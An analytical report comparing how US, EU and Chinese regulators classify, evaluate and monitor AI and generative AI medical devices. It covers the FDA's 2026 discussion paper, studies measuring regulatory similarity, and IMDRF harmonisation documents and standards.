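Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, wants objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that if a small difference in how a company describes its product can bring much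 heavier requirements, companies will design their products to avoid those requirements instead of to reduce risk.

Some jumps in the evidence required are unavoidable, because a company either has to run a prospective trial or it doesn't. The FDA could make them smaller by letting the number of test cases rise gradually with the risk. The Chamber also objects to treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that collects points for the next appointment with one that recommends changing a dose immediately, but the first axis already separates those two. It is harder to compare tools that show the same text to different readers. The FDA's concern seems justified there, because a radiologist with the scan open can see that a sentence in the draft is wrong, and the patient usually can't.

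### Exams first, then practice

Before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Medical schools don't test students on every case they will ever meet, and the FDA reasons that nobody can do so for these devices either. The maker would first put the finished product, as hospitals will use it, through a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests that a tester can run quickly and repeat. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and the maker would use those that fit the product's purpose and risk. For the report program they might look like this:

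| Group | What the FDA would want to test | A possible test for the report program |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Spotting emergencies, staying within its purpose, admitting uncertainty | Does it flag a blood clot in the lung, and refuse to choose a chemotherapy? |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Does it convert units correctly and follow current guidelines? |
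| Generalizability | Consistency across repeats and wordings, and across groups of patients | Does it reach the same finding in 30 runs on one scan? |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing errors in its tools, stopping for human approval | Does it ask before it books a follow-up scan? |

Good benchmark results would not be enough, because tests away from the clinic can miss problems with how people use the software and how it fits into their work. So the FDA adds "clinical confirmation", with five methods that bring the software progressively closer to patients. The maker can run it on past cases, run it alongside doctors without affecting care, have trained actors play patients, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or run a prospective study, which the FDA doesn't expect for every device. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus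 of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. A median clinician is a fairly low bar for software that acts alone, because half of all clinicians are at least as good.

Many benchmarks are public, so a foundation model may have seen the questions in training, which is less likely with a set of archived hospital scans. If a model answers 80% of unseen questions correctly, but 30% of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%. The FDA names this contamination as a problem, along with tests on which most models already score near the top and tests that don't represent real patients. It is considering letting independent organisations keep the test sets and run parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

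The Chamber objects to the comparison with doctors because "competency" implies a general ability the software may not have. It would rather test the specific tasks in the intended purpose. The FDA's plan largely does that already, since the maker would choose the elements to fit the device, so part of the dispute is about wording. The more important problem is that medical exams work on people partly because someone who can handle the hard questions can nearly always handle the easy ones, and examiners can't assume this of a language model. High marks are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would do on anything the exam left out, which makes the repeated runs and reworded questions more valuable than the knowledge test.

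*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic problem. A maker is supposed to derive its pass marks from a statement of what the device has to do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for software whose outputs vary. The report program's benchmark score has no clear meaning unless somebody decides beforehand which omissions count as errors and how many are tolerable.

### More checking after sale, in exchange for less before

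The most consequential question the FDA raises in the paper is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might periodically rerun the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift.

Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared and would gain from such a change, argues strongly for it. A study before sale examines one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw. Monitoring can do this, but only after patients have encountered the failures. Suppose a program that advises patients has 10,000 conversations a month, and one in 500 contains a seriously wrong answer. Clinicians who read 100 random conversations a month have only an 18% chance of seeing such an answer in any given month. For a 95% chance,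 they have to read about 1,500. At that rate, this takes 15 months, by which time the program has given about 300 seriously wrong answers.

The FDA also asks whether AI could do some of the supervising. If a second model read all 10,000 conversations, caught 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, clinicians would get about 118 conversations a month to read, 18 of them with real errors. That would be a far better use of their time, but only if the second model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. For tests before sale, the FDA would expect graders to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the device's underlying model, even when the grader is a language model. The same condition makes sense for a model that supervises a device in use.

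Lenz notes that current quality rules make a company re-verify a released product when it changes the design, but a generative device can drift without any discrete change. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The FDA has previously accepted in principle that data collected after sale can fill gaps, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

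Trading lighter review before sale for monitoring afterwards is only safe if the monitoring is compulsory, and industry's position makes that harder. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in general, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements and preferred a risk-based approach built on existing quality systems, MedTech Dive reported. For a new type of device, the FDA could write monitoring into the special controls. With that requirement, the trade looks reasonable for the poison ivy cream but still poor for the stroke drugs, where a few undetected errors could kill.

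There is also no agreement on who should do the monitoring. Stakeholders offered competing views on the FDA's approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Hospitals would still have to supply the data, since only they see what happened to the patient.

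### The model underneath

It is harder to hold "the developer" responsible when one company trained the model and another sells the device. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product, and has suggested a voluntary "master file" for information about the model. Master files already exist for other products. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares them to a capsule maker giving the FDA a confidential recipe that drug companies can refer to without seeing it. A model developer would file details of the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and its commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any use, and that the device maker would still have to prove that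 its product works.

The main weakness is that disclosure is voluntary. Medical devices are a small market for the large AI companies, and the FDA recognises that these companies have limited incentive to disclose. Innolitics hopes that developers will compete by making their customers' reviews easier. Even a complete file would help little if the developer replaced the model without notice. A device maker can protect itself with a contract that requires a fixed version and advance warning of changes, and by rerunning its own tests every night. A predetermined change control plan could then cover the expected updates.

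### What is on the market now

A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. However, Innolitics describes an UpDoc product, cleared on 23 December 2025, as a device with a language model in it. Both may be right, because Innolitics says the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions. If so, the FDA has cleared a generative model, but in the role where it can do the least damage.

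Other products reach patients without clearance. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. General chatbots fall outside device law because their makers don't sell them for medical use, even though many people ask them medical questions. The FDA's grid would therefore not apply to them, though they may be the most widely used source of medical advice from generative AI.

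In the EU, notified bodies assess generative software under the same general rules as other software. At least one product has passed. The German maker of Prof. Valmed, which uses a language model to answer doctors' questions, announced in 2025 that it had a Class IIb certificate. The EU's public database can't show how many others have passed. European law is stricter than the American proposal about the underlying model. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for some open models, to tell companies that build on them about the model's abilities and limits, while the FDA is only asking whether developers would provide this information voluntarily.

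China has promised rules but does not appear to have finished them. In its July 2025 measures, the NMPA said it would work on guidelines or review points for large models and for software that covers several diseases (English text in China Daily, 2025). *医用人工智能大模型分类管理技术探讨*, a Chinese journal article, proposes which medical large models should count as devices and which class they should be in. A new national standard, GB/T 47941.1-2026, sets terminology for AI devices in general, and the consultancy Cisema expects more parts to follow. There is no clear public sign that China has registered a generative device, although a search of registration entries could miss one. Under the existing principles, the report program would be in Class III because it reads scans and supports decisions with an immature algorithm. A chatbot that works only from typed symptoms would probably fall outside the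 device rules because it uses no device data.

### Could the three still write common tests?

The timing is good, because none of the three has detailed, settled rules for these products. Covington expects that formal American policy may be months or years away, since the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after its first discussion paper in 2019. The American and Chinese governments also say they want to work with others, though each would presumably like the others to adopt its own approach. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, hopes the American approach will be "a potential model for regulators around the world", according to the FDA. The NMPA's slides published by IMDRF (2025) list global regulatory coordination among its ten measures, and the competitiveness of Chinese devices among its aims.

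China, the EU and the US could share much of a benchmark. All three could use the same tests of whether a program gives the same answer 30 times, or calculates a dose correctly from a patient's weight. Tests of medical knowledge are harder to share because guidelines and languages differ. Shared questions would also have to stay secret, or developers could train on them, and each government might suspect the others of leaking them to their own companies.

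The regulators could avoid this by agreeing on a shared method while each writes its own questions in secret. The method would set how many times to repeat a question, how to reword it and what counts as a serious error. To check that their graders apply it the same way, the regulators could have doctors in all three places mark the same few hundred answers. That would require little trust and no confidential files. It would put the three on the second rung of the ladder, shared technical standards.

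Sharing results would be harder, because a company might build its device on an American model at home and a Chinese model in China. The FDA would judge the finished product, so the two versions would count as separate devices, and a good score for one would be weak evidence about the other.

So far the visible cooperation is between the US and the UK. Officials from the FDA and Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, discussed their frameworks for generative AI in Boston on 20 October 2026 (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*). The MHRA has experience from the AI Airlock, a scheme for trying out AI devices under supervision, and plans to expand its routes for relying on trusted regulators such as the FDA, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Their progress is weak evidence that China would join, because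 the two countries share a language and already trust each other's reviewers.

Waiting for formal guidance could also be a mistake. Covington notes that the FDA accepted its first change control plans in 2020, well before it had guidance on them, so the policy grew out of individual decisions. If generative devices follow the same path, the first few clearances will set the American standard, and that standard will be recorded in confidential files that Chinese and European reviewers cannot read.

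## How similar are the three systems when someone measures it?

Generative devices are too new for much comparison, but regulators in all three places have been dealing with lung nodule detectors for years. Side by side, their treatment of this product looks like this:

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk class | II | IIa or higher, depending on how the assessor reads Rule 11 | III |
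| Reviewer | FDA | A notified body that the maker chooses and pays | NMPA, with a provincial inspection of domestic makers |
| Typical evidence | Standalone test and reader study | Clinical evaluation, which can draw on medical literature and an equivalent device's data | Clinical trial, which can be a reader study on archived scans |
| Public record | Summary with sample sizes and results | Database entry without results | Registration entry, and a review report for some products |

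The American and Chinese risk classes differ more than the evidence does. For its FDA submission, Fujifilm had radiologists read scans with and without its software, and the worked example in the Chinese guideline is the same kind of study. An American Class II file and a Chinese Class III file for a nodule detector may therefore contain fairly similar tests. A 2015 Chinese guideline already asked for trial data from AI that detects or diagnoses disease, according to Zhang and colleagues.

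The public records, compared in the bottom row of the table, limit what anyone can measure. Chinese records give a device's class and intended use, but the NMPA's website has no keyword filter, so Zhang and Yan had to search a separate database. For most devices, the three systems' public records share little more than a name, a short description and a risk class. The largest attempt to measure similarity uses only those three fields.

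### Do the same features lead to the same class?

Under the EU's rules, a device tends to move to a higher class if it enters the body, stays there for a long time or runs on power. If American and Chinese regulators think about risk in the same way, then knowing these features should help to predict a device's American or Chinese class. Han and Ceross (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI*, tested this on 141,942 records of devices of all kinds:

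| | Records | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53,745 | 3% | 53% | 45% |
| China | 65,703 | 2% | 57% | 41% |
| European Union (IIa and IIb combined) | 22,494 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

The samples are not representative of each market. For example, the American sample contains only devices with a 510(k) clearance or premarket approval, and most Class I devices in the US need neither.

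Han and Ceross took seven features from the EU rules: whether a device is implantable, is meant for more than 30 days of use, enters the body surgically, runs on power, is sterile, takes measurements and is reusable. They trained a model to predict each device's class, first from its text description alone and again with the seven features added. The improvement shows how much the European features help predict the class.

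They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two figures. Recall is the share of devices in a class that the model finds, which is the same thing as sensitivity. Precision is the share of the devices it puts in the class that really belong there. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 devices are in Class III, and the model puts 120 devices there, 90 of them correctly. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 75%, and its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 = 0.82. A perfect model scores 1. Averaging F1 over the classes gives the EU's 420 Class III devices as much weight as its 12,255 Class II devices.

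The result depends on how one identifies each device's features. Han and Ceross ran the same keyword search on device descriptions from all three places, which is the fairest comparison. They also tried the best method available for each place. For China, this meant identifying features from the first two digits of a device's catalogue code as well as its description.

| Classes to predict | Gain in F1, same keyword search everywhere | Gain in F1, best method for each place |
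|---|---|---|
| European | +0.006 | +0.192 |
| Chinese | +0.004 | +0.024 |
| American | +0.003 | +0.006 |

The figure of 0.192 is circular, because Han and Ceross derived the European features mainly from the classification rule in each device's record, and that rule largely determines the class. Of the others, only the Chinese 0.024 is more than negligible. If precision and recall are equal, this means the model finds about 24 more devices in every 1,000 of a class. With the same keyword search everywhere, the gain falls to about four. Han and Ceross attribute at least 80% of the larger gain to the extraction method, not to real overlap between the rules.

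Han and Ceross also ran the test in the other direction. Features from China's device catalogue improved predictions of European classes by 0.004 and of American classes by 0.005. Features from American product codes improved neither European nor Chinese predictions. They call the transfer "sparse, asymmetric, and weak", and warn against assuming that regulators who use the same vocabulary also classify devices the same way.

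The warning is sensible, but the small gains are weaker evidence of difference than they look. American features improved predictions of American classes by only 0.008, and European features improved them by 0.007. Chinese features improved predictions of Chinese classes by 0.021, and European features improved them by 0.023. Foreign features therefore helped about as much as domestic ones. The gains are small everywhere because the device description already contains most of the information. If it includes the words "hip prosthesis", adding that the device is implantable does little to improve the prediction. Two countries with identical rules could therefore produce a gain close to zero. The paper's checks support this explanation. The Chinese gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.026 depending on how much detail the model could take from the text, and was largest when the text model was weakest.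 Han and Ceross say that the gains neither prove nor disprove that the systems are compatible.

A different test in the same paper is more informative. Han and Ceross trained a model only on American and Chinese devices, then had it classify European ones. It scored 0.384 and put 97.9% of the EU's Class I devices in Class II. The most likely explanation is that the EU's Class I contains whatever no rule moves higher, while the FDA and the NMPA assign particular product types to Class I, so the training data had no class defined by exclusion. Giving the European sample the same small share of Class I devices as the American and Chinese samples did not help.

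Without Class I, the score rose to 0.745. Part of the increase is misleading, because 97% of the remaining devices are in Class II. A program that labeled them all Class II would score 0.98 on that class, slightly better than the model's 0.97. The model's score of 0.52 on Class III is more meaningful, since that program would score zero there. This score is consistent with the paper's finding that implantable and invasive devices tend to be in the highest class in all three places. The regulators seem to agree more about which devices are most dangerous than about how to classify the rest.

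### How much of this applies to AI software?

Comparing the systems on these seven features reveals little about medical software, because the features hardly distinguish one piece of software from another. A nodule detector isn't implantable, sterile or invasive. Regulators generally treat software as a powered device, and the detector arguably measures something, since it reports the size of each nodule. An app that measures patches of mild acne on photos would have the same profile. The two products differ in how ill the patient may be and how far the doctor relies on the output, but the seven features include neither of these, nor the maturity of the algorithm, which matters so much in China.

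The features were also hard to extract, even for ordinary devices. Descriptions in the EU's database average 36 characters, about the length of "software for lung nodule detection". People who labelled the features by hand for a sample of 150 devices from each place couldn't decide from the text in 51.7% of the European cases, compared with 15.3% of the Chinese and 19.8% of the American ones. Where they could decide, fewer than a third of the features the automatic method found in European devices were correct. Errors on this scale would hide a good deal of real agreement.

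The study is good evidence that a classification tool trained on American devices shouldn't be trusted in Europe, but weak evidence about whether the FDA, the NMPA and a notified body would judge a nodule detector differently. To find that out, someone would have to take a few dozen AI products sold in all three markets and compare each product's class, evidence and restrictions on use across them.

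### Comparing the texts of the rules

An earlier study, *Transforming Medical Regulations into Numbers* (Han and Bergmann, 2025), compared regulators' texts rather than their classifications. It covered 664 American, European and Chinese regulations and guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Han and Bergmann sorted the sentences by keyword into animal studies, clinical trials, testing and everything else. They then used the language model BERT to turn each group of texts into a list of numbers, and compared the lists.

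The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if opposite. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so a smaller distance means more similar texts. The paper concludes that the EU and the US are closest on clinical trials and testing. On animal studies, it concludes that China is closer to the US (a distance of 0.33) than to the EU (0.72).

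The paper's numbers can't support its conclusions. A cosine distance is never negative, yet three of the paper's eleven are, including the one between the EU and the US for clinical trials (−0.089). The paper calls that value both a sign of "general dissimilarity" and the closest match in its category. If the figures are similarities mislabeled as distances, the ranking reverses, and China and the EU have the most similar rules on animal studies. In ten of the eleven comparisons, the spread of the values is also larger than their average.

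The paper also reports that each country's rules have become more similar from one year to the next, and it presents this as a sign of harmonisation. But this measure compares a country's rules with its own rules from the year before, so a country that ignored the others would still score highly if it changed its rules slowly.

Even if the numbers were correct, similar wording would be weak evidence of similar requirements. "Sensitivity must exceed 80%" and "sensitivity must exceed 95%" would produce almost the same list of numbers, but a nodule detector could meet the first and fail the second.

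### How many products have approval in more than one market?

The overlap in approved products is closer to what companies and patients care about. In *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) found 222 AI devices that reached the US market between January 2015 and March 2020, and 240 that reached the European market in the same period. Of these, 124 reached both.

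The paper gives the overlap as 27%, but this counts the shared devices twice in the total. Kayser-Bril's *Medical devices using AI/ML are poorly regulated* counts 338 different devices, which makes the overlap 37%. The overlap is easier to interpret as a share of each market. Of the American devices, 56% were also on sale in Europe, and 52% of the European devices were also on sale in the US.

Of the 124 shared devices, 80 reached Europe first. Those that used the American 510(k) route typically got their CE mark 137 days before their FDA clearance. Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that Europe may have assessed devices less rigorously. Of the 240 European devices, 85 were in Class I, where the maker declares compliance itself.

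That comparison is now out of date, as *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Wellnhofer, 2022) points out. Nearly all of it predates the MDR, a stricter European law than the one it replaced, which is likely to put most AI software in Class IIa or higher. Europe may therefore no longer be the quicker market.

Wang reports that seven AI devices had clearance in both the US and China, and that American clearance typically came 8 to 14 months earlier. Wang takes these figures from a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* by Liu, Yu and Dillon, who counted 59 Chinese approvals up to mid-2023. By that count, about 12% of China's approved AI devices also had American clearance, compared with 52% of European devices. The number of shared devices has probably grown since, along with Chinese approvals.

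The delay is weak evidence that Chinese reviewers are slower. American products usually reach China after the US because of China's home-approval rule for imports, however fast the review is. Seven products are also too few for a reliable average.

Overlap also depends on which companies apply. Large companies made 31% of the devices on both the American and European lists, but only 9% of those sold only in the US and 8% of those sold only in Europe. A small Swedish company may have a good product but no money for an American submission, so a device's absence from a market doesn't mean a regulator refused it.

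Approval in two markets does not show that the regulators judge alike. Suppose two regulators review the same products, and each approves 90% of them independently of the other. They will both approve 81% and both refuse 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time by chance. A researcher would need data on refusals to show that regulators agree more often than they would by chance, and these studies include only approvals.

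### Why the national totals can't be compared

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* lists 950 AI devices for the US, more than 240 for Europe and 59 for China. These figures are from different years, so they don't show that the US approves 16 times as many devices as China. The Chinese figure is from 2023 and the European one from 2020, while the American one must be later than October 2023, when the FDA's list had 691 entries.

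The three totals count different things, so using the same date for all of them would not make them comparable. Siemens' nodule detector has at least three American clearances, one for each version. Zhang and Yan count approvals for major changes to a Chinese device but leave out routine renewals. One European certificate can cover several products, and a European total may include Class I software that no outside body assessed.

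The search method can matter even more. Zhang and Yan found 154 AI devices in China, while Han, Ceross and colleagues found 43 by searching the national device database. Muehlematter and colleagues found 91% of their American devices in official databases, but only 63% of their European ones. They found the rest through news articles, company websites and similar sources, so they probably missed some. The real overlap may therefore be larger than 124.

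Percentages within one system are somewhat safer, because errors in the total partly cancel out. About 80% of the AI devices in China are in Class III, compared with roughly 1% in the US and in Europe under its old law. That gap is far too large to result from search terms, but it is a difference in labels and not necessarily in evidence.

### Which rungs of the ladder do the measurements reach?

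The three systems clearly share vocabulary, the lowest level of similarity, though less completely than it seems. All three sort devices by risk, but Han and Ceross's model failed on European Class I devices because "Class I" covers a different set of products there.

The next level of similarity is shared technical standards. None of these studies directly measured how often companies use the same methods in different markets. The best evidence is still the individual files and guidelines, where ISO 14971 and reader studies appear repeatedly. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the rules for a robotic arm that reads brain signals to help patients recover movement. European and American rules refer to the same international safety standard for medical electrical equipment, and China uses its own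 national equivalents. The three systems seem to share standards for risk analysis and quality systems, but not for details such as how accurate a nodule detector has to be.

It is unclear whether the three systems reach the third rung, shared evidence. The 124 products in both Europe and the US and the seven in both the US and China show that one product can satisfy two regulators, but not whether the company used the same study twice or ran a new one. Sharma and colleagues judge that evidence of compliance from one system can rarely be used in another, but they base this on reading laws, not on counting submissions. Someone could check at least part of this now by searching the NMPA's review reports for the numbers of readers and scans that American summaries give for each study. For Europe, the check would depend on manufacturers opening their files.

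None of the studies measures reliance or mutual recognition. The months between approvals are consistent with each regulator doing its own review, but also with companies applying later in the second market. Mutual recognition works inside the EU, and at the time of Muehlematter and colleagues' study, treaties extended it to Switzerland and Turkey. Those countries had first agreed on common rules for devices and for the bodies that assess them. China, the EU and the US have no such common law, and none of the studies found a product that one of the three had approved based on another's decision.

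## What have regulators agreed on internationally?

Most of what China, the EU and the US have agreed about medical AI is in non-binding documents from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which is voluntary. Technical standards, which engineers write in other organisations, probably affect a company's daily work more.

### A forum with no power over its members

According to Han and Bergmann, the IMDRF dates from 2011 and took over from the Global Harmonization Task Force. China joined in 2013. The other members of the management committee are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and MedTech Europe's *News from Japan* (2025) reported that Switzerland had joined them. The chair rotates each year. The US held it in 2014 and 2024, Brazil in 2016, China in 2018, Japan in 2025 and Singapore in 2026.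 The forum has kept working through the war in Ukraine, with Russia still a member.

Under its terms of reference (IMDRF, 2024), IMDRF decides by consensus rather than by vote, gives each delegation an equal say, and lets members opt out of implementing a decision in exceptional cases. The consensus rule has since loosened a little. IMDRF's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) call committee members "voting members", and its *Outcome Statement* (2026) records that the committee admitted a network of South-East Asian regulators by a "sufficient majority", though that decision concerned membership and not a technical document.

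A working group, usually including people from industry, drafts each technical document. The public comments on the draft, and the committee approves the final text. Each regulator then decides whether to use it and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

The IMDRF's membership grew from 17 to 47 during its 2021–2025 plan, after it let regulators outside its committee become affiliates. IMDRF (2025) says its members serve almost 5 billion people. Quality Digest argues that the FDA has limited full committee membership to keep the forum from drifting from American priorities. China has also been active in the Global Harmonization Working Party, which elected the NMPA's deputy commissioner Xu Jinghe as its chair in 2023. According to China Daily's *Drug regulators strive to tackle AI challenge* (2023), Xu said the party covered more than half of the world's population and had issued 48 guidelines.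 The Working Party has since withdrawn from the IMDRF, where it had observer-like status, but the NMPA remains on the IMDRF's committee.

### What the three say they have adopted

Each year the IMDRF publishes a report in which members grade themselves. "Implemented" means that the regulator follows all the relevant elements of a document. "Partly implemented" means that it follows a modified version or applies the document to fewer products. The September 2026 edition, IMDRF (2026), covers 35 documents. The EU reports that it has fully implemented 30 of them, China 23 and the US 21. These are the grades for the documents that matter most for AI:

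| Document | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of software as a medical device (2013) | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented |
| Risk framework (2014) | Implemented | Implemented | Partly |
| Clinical evaluation (2017) | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented |
| Machine learning terms (2022) | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented |
| Software-specific risk (2025) | Partly | Implemented | Implemented |
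| Good machine learning practice (2025) | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented |

The grades are rough, and the national rules are better evidence of what each regulator does. The US reported that it partly followed the risk framework in 2024, fully in 2025 and partly again in 2026, although American device classes worked in much the same way throughout. In the year to September 2026, China raised its grade from "partly" to "implemented" on six documents about reviewers and review bodies. Four of the six concern outside bodies that review devices on a regulator's behalf. Brazil, Canada and Singapore mark those four as not applicable, and the NMPA's own centre reviews Class III files, so it is unclear what China has implemented.

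### One definition with three borders

Under the IMDRF's definition, software as a medical device serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. According to IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), software is part of a machine if the machine needs it to do its medical job. A nodule detector therefore meets the definition even though it needs a scanner's images, because the scanner works without it.

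China makes the same distinction, and its device catalogue sorts stand-alone software into six groups, including treatment planning, image processing and decision support (Han and colleagues give the full list). But national device rules exclude some software that fits the IMDRF's definition. China excludes software that uses no device data, and the US excludes some decision support software. European guidance uses a wider term, "medical device software", which also covers software that drives a machine.

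All three regulators rate themselves "implemented" here, which is accurate for a nodule detector. Their differences affect products that may or may not count as medical devices, such as chatbots and advice tools. This group includes many of the new generative products.

### The risk framework

The framework of 2014 sorts software by two things: how serious the patient's situation is, and how much the medical decision depends on what the software reports. Together they give four categories, with IV the highest:

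| What the software does | Patient in a non-serious situation | Patient in a serious situation | Patient in a critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs care | I | I | II |
| Drives the next step in care | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Assigning a product to a category takes judgement. A lung nodule detector could belong under "treats or diagnoses" because it detects a disease, or under "drives" because it helps a doctor to diagnose one. Depending on that choice and on whether the assessor regards possible lung cancer as critical or serious, the detector could fall into category II, III or IV.

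The IMDRF wrote in the document that the framework is "not a regulatory classification" and doesn't imply that classification rules are converging. The EU nonetheless came close to adopting it as one. If categories IV, III, II and I correspond to the EU's Classes III, IIb, IIa and I, the table in the EU's current guidance matches the framework in six of nine boxes. In the other three, the framework gives the lowest category and the EU gives Class IIa, because the current Rule 11 starts at that class for software that informs medical decisions. On the most natural reading of the Commission's proposed Rule 11, only the box for software that informs care in a serious situation would still differ.

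China's top class, Class III, is broad because its 2021 principles don't consider how ill the patient is, which is one of the framework's two dimensions. New software that suggests treatments for mild acne is in Class III in China but would be in category I or II under the framework.

The US seems to have partly adopted the IMDRF framework. The FDA assigns classes by product type, so a new nodule detector gets the same class as the older detectors it resembles. The framework's influence is easier to see in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, whose two axes closely resemble the IMDRF's.

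### Clinical evaluation, and a withdrawal

The 2017 guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts: the link between the software's output and the disease, the accuracy of the output, and its value in the intended patients. The EU adopted almost all of this structure in its 2020 guidance.

In China, the evidence required depends on whether the product is exempt, can be compared with a similar one or needs a clinical trial. A company could reuse much of its European argument there, but that would not settle whether the product needs a trial.

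The FDA adopted the IMDRF text as its own guidance in December 2017 and withdrew it in early January 2026. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) places the withdrawal among changes that lean towards deregulation, and *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (McCarty, 2026) makes a similar connection. Eight months later the US still graded itself "implemented" on this document. The grade may be defensible in substance, because the FDA's 2022 imaging guidance still expects makers of detection software to provide standalone tests and reader studies, so the withdrawal changes little for a nodule detector. But it does show how easily a member can drop an agreed text, since the FDA had helped to write this one and broke no commitment by withdrawing it.

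### Ten principles of good machine learning practice

The FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles on 27 October 2021. The IMDRF issued its own version in January 2025, and Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call the two sets "practically identical". The ten are:

1. Understand the intended purpose, and involve experts from several fields throughout.
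2. Follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security.
3. Use clinical data that represent the intended patients.
4. Keep training data independent of test data.
5. Choose a suitable reference standard, such as an expert panel that decides which spots are nodules.
6. Fit the model to the available data and the intended purpose.
7. Assess the doctor and the software together, not only the software.
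8. Test under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear, essential information.
10. Monitor the model in use, and manage the risks of retraining it.

IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) presents its principles as a "call to action" for regulators and standards bodies. The principles contain no numbers. Under Principle 3, a sample should be of "adequate size", which a maker with 100 nodule scans could claim to meet as easily as one with 470.

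National rules fill the gap in different ways:

| Principle | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Nodule scans from all main regions of China | Explicit duty under the AI Act, due in 2028 | Recommendations in FDA guidance |
| Doctor and software together | Reader study in the guideline's worked example | Part of the clinical evaluation, with no fixed study design | Reader study usual for detection software |
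| Monitoring in use | Research after sale in new settings | Legal duty to collect data throughout the device's life | No general duty to keep measuring accuracy |

All three claim full implementation of principle 10, yet an American company can sell a nodule detector for years without measuring its accuracy again.

China had no grade for this IMDRF document in 2025 and reported full implementation in 2026. This is weak evidence that the IMDRF changed Chinese practice, because the NMPA's 2022 guideline already covered most of the same content. The nodule guideline is stricter than the IMDRF principle on separating training data from test data, because it requires makers to prove that no scan appears in both sets.

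Three English-speaking countries settled the text of these principles, and the wider forum adopted it almost unchanged. The same three countries published principles for change control plans in 2023 and for transparency in 2024, according to Ropes & Gray. China joined the agreement on good machine learning practice late, when the wording was nearly fixed. Its late entry probably made agreement quicker, but it also gave China less reason to feel bound by the result.

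### The standards underneath

In practice, much of the agreement comes from three international standards. ISO 13485 covers a company's quality system, ISO 14971 risk management, and IEC 62304 how a company develops and maintains software. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists all three among its references.

ISO and IEC standards have more legal force than the IMDRF's documents. Since February 2026, American rules on quality systems have incorporated ISO 13485. In the EU, a company that follows the European editions of ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. China issues its own versions, such as YY/T 0287 for ISO 13485 and YY/T 0664 for IEC 62304. The "T" marks a recommended standard, though in practice reviewers expect manufacturers to follow it or justify an alternative.

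A company that uses ISO 14971 lists the hazards of its product, estimates how likely and severe the harm from each is, reduces the risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, so two companies or two regulators can apply it correctly and accept different numbers of missed nodules.

IEC 62304 leaves similar room for interpretation. It has three safety classes, A to C, and C is for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury. When choosing a class, companies may consider safeguards outside the software, including medical procedures. A company could therefore argue that its nodule detector belongs in a lower class because a radiologist reads every scan. China's nodule guideline gives all such software the most severe rating, so the company would need fuller documentation for China even if it used the same standard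 everywhere.

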